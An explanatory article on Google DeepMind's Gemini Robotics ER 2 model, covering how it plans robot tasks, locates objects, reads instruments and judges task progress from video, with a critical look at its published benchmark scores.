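# Gemini Robotics ER 2: Google's reasoning model for robots

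## The release of 30 July 2026 and what an embodied reasoning model does

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is an AI model that plans and supervises robots' work. Google DeepMind released it on 30 July 2026. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which means reasoning about a robot's physical surroundings and tasks. The model takes in pictures from a robot's cameras and an instruction from a person. It works out the steps of the task, calls other software to carry out each one, and checks from the pictures whether the step has worked. It does not produce the commands that drive the robot's motors.

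Google engineers Hansen and Xu (2026) described the model in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* as a step change in video understanding, task orchestration and multi-robot collaboration. Video understanding here means following a camera feed to judge how far a task has progressed and when it is finished, such as whether a light bulb is tight or when to stop pouring coffee. Orchestration means choosing, ordering and checking calls to other software until a multi-step task is complete. Collaboration means that robots of different builds can split a job and hand parts of it to one another. These are Google's claims about its own product, and they mainly compare it with ER 1.6, which Google had released three and a half months earlier.

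ER 2 is a vision-language model (VLM): it takes images or video together with text, and it answers in text. The other two models that Google DeepMind released that day are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, set out what each of the three is for:

- Gemini Robotics 2 is the larger VLA, and it controls two-armed robots and entire humanoids, from the feet to the fingertips.
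- Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner, which communicates with people, lays out tasks of several steps and tracks them until they are done.
- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, without an internet connection, and that developers can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data.

Google uses the name "Gemini Robotics 2" for both the larger VLA and the whole release, so readers can easily credit ER 2 with things the VLA did. When Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid ties a knot or seals a plastic bag in Google's demonstrations, the VLA is moving its fingers. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor to that VLA on 10 November.

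### From an instruction to a movement

Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the main page of the developer documentation, uses "put the apple in the bowl" as its household example. ER 2 breaks that instruction into three steps: locate, grasp and place.

A developer must first give the model a list of functions that the robot's software can perform, each with a name and a description. The person then types or speaks the instruction, and ER 2 receives it with a picture of the table. It finds the apple and the bowl in the picture and can return the position of each as a pair of coordinates. It then issues a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to run one of the listed functions. If a VLA carries out that function, the request needs little more than a short phrase such as "pick up the apple".

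The VLA then combines the phrase with its own view of the scene and readings of the robot's current posture, and produces the numbers that move the arm and close the fingers. ER 2 outputs only text, whereas the model card for the smaller VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists its output as "robot actions as numerical values".

When the arm has finished, the developer's program sends the result back to ER 2, which compares it with what the camera shows. A prompt in the sample code from Google's *Robotics with streaming* lists the model's options at each check. If the current step is going well, the model acknowledges this and lets the robot carry on. If the step is complete, the model calls a function named "run_instruction" with the next one, in this case putting the apple in the bowl. If the whole goal is achieved, it resets and informs the user. If the apple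 has rolled away, ER 2 can order the grasp again without restarting the task.

A VLA is only one of the things ER 2 can call. Google's *Task orchestration* gives the model a nearly identical job, moving a blue block into an orange bowl, but offers it only two functions. One sends the gripper to a point at either of two heights, and the other opens or closes it. The Japanese edition of the page, Google's *タスク オーケストレーション*, shows the resulting nine calls. The gripper opens, moves above the block, descends, closes and rises, then moves above the bowl, descends, opens and rises again. ER 2 has to supply every waypoint, and the controller only moves the gripper there. The robot is a mock one whose functions only print a line of text, so the example illustrates planning but provides no evidence about grasping.

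How detailed the ER model's instructions must be therefore depends on what it can call. A capable VLA can do quite a lot alone. As an example of the VLA's whole-body control, Parada described asking Apollo 2 to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in its place. A separate planner is more useful for longer jobs, because something has to keep track of which objects are already away and which step comes next. Parada said ER 2 can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

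This arrangement predates ER 2 and is not unique to Google. Many humanoid robots use two models in the same way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Hansen and Xu wrote that ER 2 can hand motor execution to any VLA, so a developer can in principle keep the planner and change the robot. The planner can also look something up with Google Search, or work on the next step while the robot carries out the current one.

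A VLA usually runs on top of lower-level controllers. For its on-device VLA, Google DeepMind recommends separate controllers for balance, force and collision-free motion, and an ER model for semantic safety (avoiding actions that are dangerous because of what objects and situations mean). The ER model is one part of a robot's control system and cannot make up for faults in the other parts. A robot may drop an apple even when the plan is good, and a dexterous VLA will carry out a mistaken instruction. A success rate for a robot "running ER 2" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which system controlled its movements.

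### The specification, and what Google leaves out

ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that Google released in May 2026. It accepts any mix of text, images, video and audio. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, the standard and live-streaming versions can both take in up to 131,072 tokens and put out up to 65,536. The model outputs only text, so a robot needs separate software to turn that text into speech.

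A language model processes its input and output as tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. As a rule of thumb for Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, ER 2's input limit would be between 79,000 and 105,000 words, about the length of a novel.

For a robot, though, video uses the most tokens. The same guide counts a video file at 263 tokens per second, so a little over eight minutes of footage would fill the whole allowance, before any instructions or function descriptions. (Developers can change the rate by choosing a different image resolution.) Audio uses only 32 tokens per second. Eight minutes is not much more than the "several minutes" that Google gives as the length of ER 2's tasks, so a developer planning a longer task would have to be selective about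 which images to send. The base model's limit is nearly eight times as high, at up to a million tokens, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). Google does not explain the reduction.

Google says much less about how it made the model. ER 2's own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes the training data in one sentence, as the Gemini 3.5 datasets plus "additional datasets representing various embodied reasoning tasks". It does not give the size of the additional data or list the tasks. Google also does not say which robots appear in the data, how much of it comes from simulation, or who labelled it, and does not give the number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

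The card refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for everything else about training and architecture. That card refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The robotics data distinguishes ER 2 from these general-purpose models, so ER 2's card would be the natural place to describe it.

The ER 2 card relies on the same chain of references for known limitations, so it lists none specific to robots, which is odd for a robotics model. The card for On-Device 2 is more informative. In it, Google DeepMind names the kinds of training data (images, text, and robot sensor and action data), though again without quantities, and acknowledges that the model is limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints.

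Outsiders can't check whether the robots, rooms and tasks in the test videos are new to the model or resemble its training material. A high score is more impressive if they are new. The lack of a proper description of the training data doesn't mean the scores are inflated, but it makes them weaker evidence of how ER 2 would do on somebody else's robot.

### Earlier versions

ER 2 is the fourth model in a line that began on 12 March 2025, when *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) introduced Gemini Robotics-ER and the first Gemini Robotics VLA. Google has therefore had separate models for reasoning and acting since the line began. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report from that month, treats an understanding of space and physics as a foundation for any robot agent, which must then also learn to act.

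Google built both models on Gemini 2.0. The first ER model was much better than Gemini 2.0 at pointing to things in a picture and locating them in three dimensions. When shown a coffee mug, it could propose a two-finger grasp on the handle and a safe path for the hand to approach it. Google offered the model only to selected testers, including the robot makers Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics.

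ER 1.5 followed on 25 September 2025 and was the first Gemini Robotics model that Google opened to all developers. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) presented an adjustable "thinking budget", which limits how many tokens the model may use for reasoning before it answers. Developers can set a low budget for faster answers on simple tasks, such as pointing at an object, or a higher one for better accuracy on harder tasks, such as planning an assembly in several steps.

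ER 1.6, released on 14 April 2026, added the ability to read instruments such as pressure gauges and sight glasses, the small windows that show the level of liquid in a tank or pipe. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) traces the idea to Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged robot Spot tours industrial sites and photographs the instruments there. Google withdrew ER 1.6 on 31 August, a month after ER 2 came out.

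Google calls three things in ER 2 a step change. Collaboration between robots is the most clearly new of them, since neither the ER 1.5 nor the ER 1.6 announcement offered anything like it. ER 1.5 already had some form of the other two. It could call a VLA or a developer's own functions to carry out a plan, and it could identify when events happened in a video. When Byrne and Xia gave it a clip of robotic arms putting away pens, it returned the start and end times of each step to the second. That clip was a finished recording, whereas Google claims ER 2 can follow a continuous feed while the robot is still working, quickly enough for the robot to change course.

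The underlying general-purpose model also changed over these sixteen months, from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of ER 2's improvement on its predecessors may come from the better base model, and comparing it with earlier ER models cannot show how much. A comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash is more informative because that model has the same foundation but none of the additional robotics data.

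## Locating objects and reading instruments in images

ER 2 gives an object's position as coordinates in the camera's picture, because a robot arm can't act on a phrase like "next to the bowl". The robot's other software has to convert these coordinates into places in the room. Precise pointing also helps ER 2 with finer visual work, such as reading the needle of a pressure gauge.

### Points, boxes and trajectories

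The simplest output is a point, which has the form [y, x] in Google's developer guide *Spatial reasoning*. The first number is the distance from the top of the image and the second is the distance from the left edge. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1000, so [500, 500] is the middle of an image of any size. This order is the reverse of the usual (x, y), and a program that swaps the two numbers will send the gripper to the wrong place.

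Google's standard example is a photograph of fruit, bowls and bags. The prompt asks the model to point to no more than ten items and name each one, and the reply puts a "small banana" at [376, 508]. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, the conversion to pixels is:

- x = 508 ÷ 1000 × 1,920 ≈ 975
- y = 376 ÷ 1000 × 1,080 ≈ 406

The banana is therefore slightly to the right of the picture's centre and some way above it.

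The model can also point to an object that it has to identify by reasoning. When asked which object to move to make room for a laptop, it returns the point [672, 301]. The point's label only repeats the request, so the robot's software gets the obstacle's position but not its name. A developer who needs to know whether the obstacle is a book or a full glass would need to ask for the name as well.

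The model can also count objects by pointing to each one before adding them up. Graesser and Xu showed ER 1.6 a picture of tools, and it correctly found two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pairs of pliers. They also asked for a wheelbarrow and a drill, neither of which was in the picture. ER 1.6 pointed to neither, but ER 1.5 marked a wheelbarrow. This is only one picture, and Google chose it, but the error matters for robots because an arm that receives a point for a missing object will reach for something else.

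Putting an object down also requires a point, this time on empty space. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter embodied reasoning model of the same name, which passes image coordinates to separate motion software much as ER 2 does. In the paper, a robot answers sums by laying out numbered blocks. For each block, the model supplies a point to grasp and a point to release, and the release point must lie in a free area large enough for the block. If the model misjudges which space is free, the placement fails even if the grasp was perfect.

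A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, which ER 2 describes by two opposite corners. It gives a robot the object's extent as well as its position, so the software can steer around the object or check that it will fit in the gripper. The sides of the box run parallel to the edges of the image, so a pen lying diagonally fills only a thin strip of its box, and the box does not show which way to turn the gripper. *Gemini Robotics* reports that the first Gemini Robotics-ER model could represent grasps from directly above as a point and a rotation angle. Google's spatial guide for ER 2 has no example with an angle, so a developer would have to ask the model for one or leave the choice to the VLA or other grasping software.

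ER 2 can track an object in a video, such as the red ball in Google's example, by returning one point for every frame in which the object appears. Two successive points and the time between them give the ball's speed across the picture, which a robot needs to catch or avoid the ball. But the format in the example includes only a point and a label. If the ball rolls behind a box for a few frames, the list gets shorter, and a program can't tell which frames are missing. Adding a frame number or time to the requested format would fix this.

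A trajectory is a list of points for the arm to pass through, each with a step number and a short description of the action. Google's example is moving a red pen into an organiser. The list needs much more work before a robot can follow it, because the points are positions in a flat image and do not specify how high to lift the pen or how fast to move.

ER 2 can combine points with a written plan. Given a photograph of a lunch box, a bag and some food, it produces five steps: put the fruit in the box, add the spoon, put the lid on, put the box in the bag, and add two snack bars. It also returns nine points, one for each object. The points show where the objects were when the photograph was taken, so a robot should take a new picture before each step in case the arm has moved something.

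### From a pixel to a place in the room

A pixel corresponds to a straight line running out from the camera, and the banana could be anywhere along that line. To locate the banana, the robot also needs its depth, which is its distance from the camera measured along the direction the camera faces. A depth camera or a pair of ordinary cameras can measure it.

The robot's software also needs two facts about the camera, which come from calibration. One is the focal length f in pixels, which expresses how strongly the lens magnifies. The other is the pixel (cx, cy) at which the camera's axis meets the picture, usually close to the centre. For a pixel (u, v) at depth Z, the position relative to the camera's axis is then:

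- X = (u − cx)Z/f
- Y = (v − cy)Z/f

Suppose that f is 1,400 pixels, the axis meets the picture at (960, 540) and the banana is 0.80 m away. X is then (975 − 960) × 0.80 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.9 cm to the right. Y is (406 − 540) × 0.80 ÷ 1,400, or −7.7 cm. Pixel rows are numbered from the top down, so the minus sign means the banana is 7.7 cm above the axis.

By the same arithmetic, an error of 10 units in ER 2's x coordinate, or 1% of the picture's width, is 19 pixels and shifts the target by about 1.1 cm. That would hardly matter for a banana, but it would be enough to miss a pen or put a plug beside its socket. The shift doubles if the camera is twice as far away. At the original distance, one unit is about 1 mm, so rounding coordinates to whole numbers rarely limits a robot's accuracy.

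Boxes convert in the same way. One box in Google's documentation, drawn around an item of compostable waste, is 64 units wide and 39 high. In a picture of this size, at a depth of 0.80 m, the item would measure roughly 7 cm by 2.4 cm. The software can compare these dimensions with the gripper's opening.

Measuring depth with a sensor is safer than having the model estimate it from the picture, though it adds the cost of the sensor. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) gives depth errors for ten general-purpose models, not including ER 2. Their average errors ranged from 0.31 m to 0.95 m, and from about 10% to 31% as a share of the true distance. At 0.80 m, even a 10% error is 8 cm, and the gripper would close in front of the banana or push into it. The first ER model could estimate positions in three dimensions, but Google's spatial guide for ER 2 covers only positions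 in the picture.

X, Y and Z are distances from the camera, but an arm moves relative to its own base, so converting the coordinates requires measuring the camera's position and angle. If the measured angle is wrong by one degree, the target shifts by about 1.4 cm at 0.80 m, slightly more than the 10-unit error above, and the robot can miss an object even when ER 2 has located it perfectly.

### Agentic vision and reading a gauge

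To see fine detail, ER 2 can write and run short Python programs that crop, enlarge, measure or draw on a picture before it answers. Google calls this agentic vision and introduced it in January 2026 for the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Google Adds “Agentic Vision” to Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) describes a "Think, Act, Observe" loop, in which the model plans what to look at, runs code to transform the picture, and then examines the new picture along with the old one. The developer must switch on code execution, which only ER 2's standard endpoint offers.

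This helps with reading gauges, for example. A robot on an inspection round may photograph a whole pipe assembly, with the dial taking up a small part of the frame. According to Graesser and Xu, ER 1.6 zooms in on the small details, uses points and code to estimate proportions and intervals, and then interprets the result using general knowledge.

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees. The model crops the image to the dial and marks the centre, the tip of the needle and the two ends of the scale. The code then calculates the angles between these points. If the needle is 162 degrees past zero, it has covered 0.6 of the scale, so the reading is 6 bar. An error of five degrees would change the reading by about 0.2 bar. The model must also read the unit printed on the dial, and some gauges have several needles that show different decimal places. For a sight glass, the model must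 correct for the camera angle, because the liquid looks higher or lower when viewed from one side.

Google's *Agentic vision*, the developer guide to the feature, includes an example prompt requesting a gauge's current value, its maximum value, and the number of minutes until the needle reaches the maximum "at the current rate". The input is one photograph, and the prompt gives no rate. Unless the instrument displays one, the model can only guess the third number, and the requested format has no place to note that it is a guess. A developer would do better to supply two readings and the time between them.

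The guide's other examples include measuring the liquid in a container in millilitres, listing the markings on a circuit board, and drawing coloured arrows from pieces of rubbish to the right bins. In the rubbish example, the model assigns chillies, grapes and cherries to compost, a crushed can and a plastic container to recycling, and wrappers and a tissue to the general bin.

Google has published clear figures for what agentic vision adds to ER 1.6. In Graesser and Xu's test of instrument reading, the success rates were:

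| Model | Instruments read correctly |
|---|---|
| ER 1.5 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 67% |
| ER 1.6 | 86% |
| ER 1.6 with agentic vision | 93% |

Running code halved ER 1.6's error rate from 14% to 7%, but most of its improvement over ER 1.5 did not depend on code. It is unclear whether Gemini 3.0 Flash also ran code, so its 67% may be comparable to ER 1.6's score with code (93%) or without it (86%). Graesser and Xu also did not say how close a reading had to be to count as correct.

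The gain on ordinary image tasks seems to be smaller. 9to5Google quoted a "consistent 5-10% quality boost across most vision benchmarks" for Gemini 3 Flash. At that time the model zoomed in when needed without being told to, but often needed an explicit instruction to do calculations on an image.

ER 2 extends instrument reading beyond circular dials and sight glasses. Hansen and Xu list digital displays, linear scales, rulers and liquid thermometers as additions, and they tested the model on 10 types of instrument. Digital displays are not entirely new, since Graesser and Xu had already credited ER 1.6 with reading "modern digital readouts" in April. Reading rulers and thermometers would be useful outside factories, for example in a laboratory or a kitchen.

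All of this concerns instruments that hold still. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) filmed a circular, a linear and a Vernier gauge (one with a second, sliding scale for fine readings) as the values changed at different speeds. They tested versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 and found all of them too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring. ER 2 may well do better, since the study came out in April, before ER 2 and the model it builds on. But a good score on photographs would not show that it does, because reading a needle that moves between frames is a different problem.

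### ERQA and the scores for ER 2

The main general test in this area is ERQA, short for Embodied Reasoning Question Answering, which Google introduced along with the first ER model. It consists of 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists five of the subjects:

- spatial reasoning, or how objects are arranged
- trajectory reasoning, or where a movement leads
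- action reasoning, or what to do next
- state estimation, or what condition things are in
- multi-view reasoning, or how pictures from different cameras fit together

The score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. If each question has four options, guessing would earn about 25%. With only 400 questions, a score near 66% has a margin of error of almost five percentage points either way, so a small lead could be due to chance.

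The testing procedure matters as well. LLM Stats gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 65.7%, whereas FlagEval's *ERQA Plus page*, from a Chinese evaluation project, gives the same model 59.3%. FlagEval also built a harder successor, ERQA+, which separates models more clearly:

| Model | ERQA | ERQA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5 | 59.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3% | 35.1% |
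| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8% | 21.5% |

The two Gemini models are about nine points apart on ERQA and 22 on ERQA+. Both models date from 2025, so these figures are more useful for comparing the tests than for judging the current state of the field.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 came first on both ERQA and instrument reading, ahead of ER 1.6 and the competing models in their comparison. They present the results in a chart, and the text of their post gives no numbers for either test. Google DeepMind's model card only refers readers to the post, and the company's product page has no scores. Without the numbers, readers cannot judge whether ER 2 leads by more than the margin of error. In Huxiu's *Google发布Gemini Robotics ER 2预览版，开放具身推理模型API* (31 July 2026), the commentator DongX also objected that Google had not published sufficiently complete test results for ER 2.

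A score for ER 2 on instrument reading would be hard to compare with the 93% for ER 1.6. Hansen and Xu call the ER 2 test "generalized instrument reading", and a wider range of instruments probably makes it harder, so ER 2 could read instruments better than ER 1.6 and still score lower.

ERQA also has limitations as a test for robots. A model can choose the right option out of four without being able to place a point within a centimetre, and a robot uses that point to guide its gripper. The questions have been public since March 2025, so some may be in the training data of recent models, including ER 2.

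### Small objects, poor light and repeated queries

Google's advice to developers indicates where ER 2 struggles. Google recommends cropping or enlarging small or unclear objects before sending a picture, and warns that lighting and low colour contrast can affect detection. A black cable on a dark floor is hard to detect because it is thin and contrasts little with the floor. Agentic vision can help with small objects, but enlarging a picture can't restore detail the camera didn't capture.

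Google suggests trying a common synonym if the model doesn't respond well to a term. Google also says that ER models sometimes give false information, especially when a prompt is ambiguous or a scene is unlike the training data. Such errors may only spoil a chatbot's answer, as DongX observed in Huxiu, but in a robot they can lead to collisions, damage or injury.

The model may also give a slightly different point for the same picture each time. For tasks that need high precision, Google advises developers to query it several times and average the results. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of queries. Four queries would cut an error of 1.1 cm to about 0.55 cm, and sixteen would halve it again.

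Averaging reduces only random errors. If the model always points to the shadow beside an object, or if the camera is misaligned, every answer is wrong in the same direction and so is the average. Averaging can also make things worse when the answers refer to different objects. Google's fruit picture contains a second, larger banana at [287, 609]. If a prompt asks only for "the banana" and the model picks each one half the time, the average is about [332, 559], halfway between them, and the gripper may close on nothing. A developer should first check that the points lie close together, and ask a more specific question if they do not.

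Repeated queries and more reasoning both take time. ER 2 keeps the adjustable thinking of ER 1.5, and Google recommends a higher setting for counting and estimating weight. Google's pointing example also uses "high", although a low setting is usually enough for pointing, so a developer who copies the code may wait longer than necessary for each point. The delay is harmless for a stationary object, such as a banana on a table, but if the object is moving, each answer gives a different position and their average is out of date.

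## Judging from video how far a task has got

A robot screwing a bulb into a lamp has to detect when the bulb is tight. If it stops too early, the bulb is loose and may not light, and if it keeps turning for too long, it may crack the glass or waste time. In a longer task, an error at one step can also spoil the next. For example, a robot that ties a rubbish bag badly may drop rubbish on the way to the bin.

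The robot has to look at the result of its actions to judge how far a task has got. A timer isn't enough, because the same step takes longer on some attempts than on others. A signal that the arm has completed its movement isn't enough either, because a gripper can close and rise as planned with nothing in it.

Hansen and Xu say that knowing when a task is done is one of the hardest challenges in robotics. ER 2 has three abilities that help with this. Progress classification estimates how much of a task is complete, moment finding identifies when something happened, and success detection judges whether an attempt worked.

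### Progress in five bands

To classify progress, the developer uploads a video with a short prompt. Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, uses the prompt "Watch this video and classify the task progress level at the final frame." The model replies in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read, with one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. For a half-tied rubbish bag, the reply might be `{"progress_level": "40-60"}`.

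The robot's software can act on a single answer or on how the answers change. If progress on the bag stays at 40–60% for several checks in a row, the robot is probably stuck and could try a different grip. If progress falls from 60–80% to 20–40%, the knot has probably come undone, and the robot can tie it again.

Google's example prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer the goal from the footage. A robot that has just put a cup beside a plate may have finished or may be halfway through laying the table. A developer would do better to include the robot's instruction in the prompt.

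The top band is also too wide to tell a robot when to stop, because it covers a nearly tight bulb as well as a tight one. Many attempts fail close to the end. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) presents a toolkit that turns videos of robots into progress curves. On a set of real-world tasks, the VLA π0.5 got at least 75% of the way in 38.8% of its attempts but succeeded in only 17.1%. (The toolkit uses another model to estimate progress, so the first figure is approximate.)

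Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 chose the correct band 57.4% of the time. They give the competing models' scores only in charts, which Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, transcribed for the blog of eesel, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. The charts also cover success detection:

| Model | Progress classification | Success detection (video) | Success detection (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
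| ER 2 | 57.4% | 82.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 74.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43.9% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| ER 1.6 | 42.7% | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

On progress classification, ER 2 scores 14.7 points higher than ER 1.6 and 11.2 points higher than the best general-purpose model in the comparison. It scores 13.5 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash, even though it builds on the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash. ER 2's better base model is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain over ER 1.6, and the additional robotics data probably helped a lot.

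### What 57% accuracy leaves out

A model guessing at random among the five bands would be right 20% of the time. ER 2 does much better, but still picks the wrong band about four times in ten. The consequences depend on how far off it is, which plain accuracy doesn't measure. Mistaking 55% for 65% lowers the score as much as mistaking 5% for 95%.

Two invented models illustrate the difference. Each judges 500 videos, 100 from each band, and each gets 57% right. The rows show the true band and the columns show the model's answer. Model A always misses by one band:

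| True progress | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | **57** | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–40% | 21 | **57** | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–60% | 0 | 21 | **57** | 22 | 0 |
| 60–80% | 0 | 0 | 21 | **57** | 22 |
| 80–100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 | **57** |

Model B's wrong answers are as far off as possible:

| True progress | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
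| 0–20% | **57** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| 20–40% | 0 | **57** | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| 40–60% | 21 | 0 | **57** | 0 | 22 |
| 60–80% | 43 | 0 | 0 | **57** | 0 |
| 80–100% | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **57** |

A robot could work reasonably well with model A. With model B, it would treat 43 of every 100 barely started jobs as almost finished, and restart 43 of every 100 that were almost finished.

The mean absolute error separates the two. It is the average number of bands between the answer and the truth:

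MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted band − true band|

Model A's error is 0.43 bands and model B's is 1.38. Answering "40–60%" to every video would give an error of 1.2 bands, so model B is worse by this measure than a model that ignores the video.

Google hasn't published a table like this or a mean error for ER 2. ER 2 is probably closer to model A, because neighbouring bands look alike, but the accuracy figure isn't enough to confirm this.

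Hansen and Xu also don't disclose which videos they used, how many there were, or how common each band was. If most of the videos showed nearly finished tasks, a model could beat 20% by always choosing the top band. They describe assigning each frame to a band, whereas in the developer guide, each whole video gets one band. If the score counts frames, a large total could come from a few videos, with neighbouring frames showing almost the same scene.

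The meaning of "60% complete" is also unclear. For a robot putting five bottles in a crate, a natural answer is that three are in. Tying a knot has no such unit, so one person might measure the time spent while another counts the steps remaining. RoboPulse++, the test that accompanies *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, avoids the problem by testing only whether a model can tell if progress rose or fell over an interval of video.

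### How an earlier ER model graded robots

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used mean absolute error to compare 22 models, including ER 1.5. Their test, RoboRewardBench, consists of 2,831 videos of robots with an instruction for each. The model watches the whole video and grades the final result on a five-level scale:

1. No success
2. Minimal progress
3. Partial completion
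4. Near completion
5. Perfect completion

Unlike Google's top band, level 5 is only for finished tasks. A person checked every label.

Most existing robot videos show successes, so the researchers created failures from them by cutting some short and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. A model that grades only how competent the movement is will score such videos too highly.

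ER 1.5 came 11th, with an average error of 0.906 levels. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, did slightly better at 0.851, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reached 0.691. RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, did best at 0.665. On the part of the test made up of real robot attempts with natural failures, ER 1.5's average error was 1.002 levels, though it still beat Gemini 3 Pro (1.234).

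Lee and colleagues then used the grades to train a real robot arm by reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries a task repeatedly and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earns a high score. They compared grades from ER 1.5, RoboReward 8B and a person, and measured the arm's success over 20 trials of each task:

| Source of the grades | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
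| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

On the toy task, training with ER 1.5's grades gave the arm one more success in 20 trials. Training with a person's grades gave it 14 more, so the arm could learn the task, and the quality of ER 1.5's grades limited its improvement. The drawer result is better, but still only half of what the arm achieved with a person's grades.

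These results date from January 2026 and are for a model two versions older than ER 2. They still show that a model specialized for robotics can be worse at grading robots than a general-purpose model. ER 2's lead on Google's own progress test suggests it has improved, but nobody has published an ER 2 score on RoboRewardBench.

### Moment finding and the missing second

For moment finding, the developer again uploads a video. Google's example prompt is "At what timestamp (in seconds) does the task reach successful completion?" The model returns a number, such as `{"completion_time_seconds": 14.2}`, or "null" if the task was never completed. The developer could also ask when a cup became full or a knot was tied.

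Google says robots use the answer to verify success, move to the next step and trigger corrections. If the bulb was tight at 14.2 seconds and the video runs to 20, the robot spent almost six seconds turning a tight bulb. A "null" means the bulb still isn't tight.

ER 1.5 could already do this with recorded clips. Hansen and Xu report "significant gains" in moment finding, but the text of their post includes no score from an earlier model for comparison.

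ER 2 reportedly achieved 91.3% accuracy, and the times it gave for events were off by an average of 0.96 seconds (the mean absolute distance).

The 91.3% accuracy figure is hard to interpret because Hansen and Xu don't state how close an answer must be to the correct time to count as correct. Getting within half a second that often would be impressive. A five-second tolerance would be enough for checking whether a robot had cleared a table, but useless for pouring a drink. They don't disclose the test videos or their number here either.

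The average distance can also hide large errors. A model that is off by 0.2 seconds on nine videos and 7.8 seconds on the tenth has the same average, 0.96 seconds, as a model that is off by 0.96 seconds every time, but the second would be much easier to design around. An absolute distance also doesn't show whether the model tends to be early or late. This matters for a task like pouring, because a robot that stops too early can add more, but one that stops too late spills onto the table.

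Suppose a robot pours coffee at 50 ml a second. An error of 0.96 seconds then amounts to 48 ml of coffee, nearly a fifth of a 250 ml cup. This may be acceptable for a large mug with some room at the top, but it would be far too much for an espresso.

The 0.96 seconds is an error in locating the event, and it would be the same if the model took a minute to reply. Hansen and Xu go straight from this figure to "sub-second latency", which they describe as necessary for operating robots safely. Latency is the delay between the model receiving the video and giving its answer. If the model places an event too late, this delay adds to the error. For example, if ER 2 estimated that the cup became full 0.96 seconds later than it did, and then took another 0.8 seconds to reply (an invented figure), 88 ml would have flowed in after the cup was full and before the robot began to tilt the pot back.

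The guide's example uses an uploaded file, not live pouring, and runs on the standard endpoint, which does not support Google's interface for live sessions. The streaming endpoint accepts at most one picture a second, according to Utomo, so another 50 ml of coffee flows between pictures.

Hansen and Xu also claim that ER 2 finds moments at "4x the execution speed" and a fraction of the computing cost of "much larger model categories". They don't name those models or give any times in seconds. They also don't give the length of the videos or say how much each model reasoned before answering, and both could change the ratio considerably. At four times the speed, ER 2 would answer in under a second only if the larger models answered in under four.

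The claim is plausible, since ER 2 builds on a Flash model, Google's faster and cheaper line. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 "competes closely" with the larger models on moment finding, suggesting that at least one of them did as well or better. A slightly less precise answer that arrives much sooner may well be better for a robot in motion, while the larger model might be better for checking a recording afterwards.

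### Success detection

In success detection, the model receives a task and a picture or video of an attempt at it, and judges only whether the attempt succeeded. The robot can then move on or try again. Google's video guide has no separate prompt for success detection, although the "null" in moment finding serves much the same purpose.

Google DeepMind (2026) had already listed the ability to judge a task's progress among the improvements in ER 1.6. With ER 2, Google extended it from still pictures to raw video, which Hansen and Xu say helps to catch spills, slips and misalignments during a task. For example, video might show that a robot spilled half the coffee while moving a cup, even if a photograph taken at the end shows the cup upright on the table.

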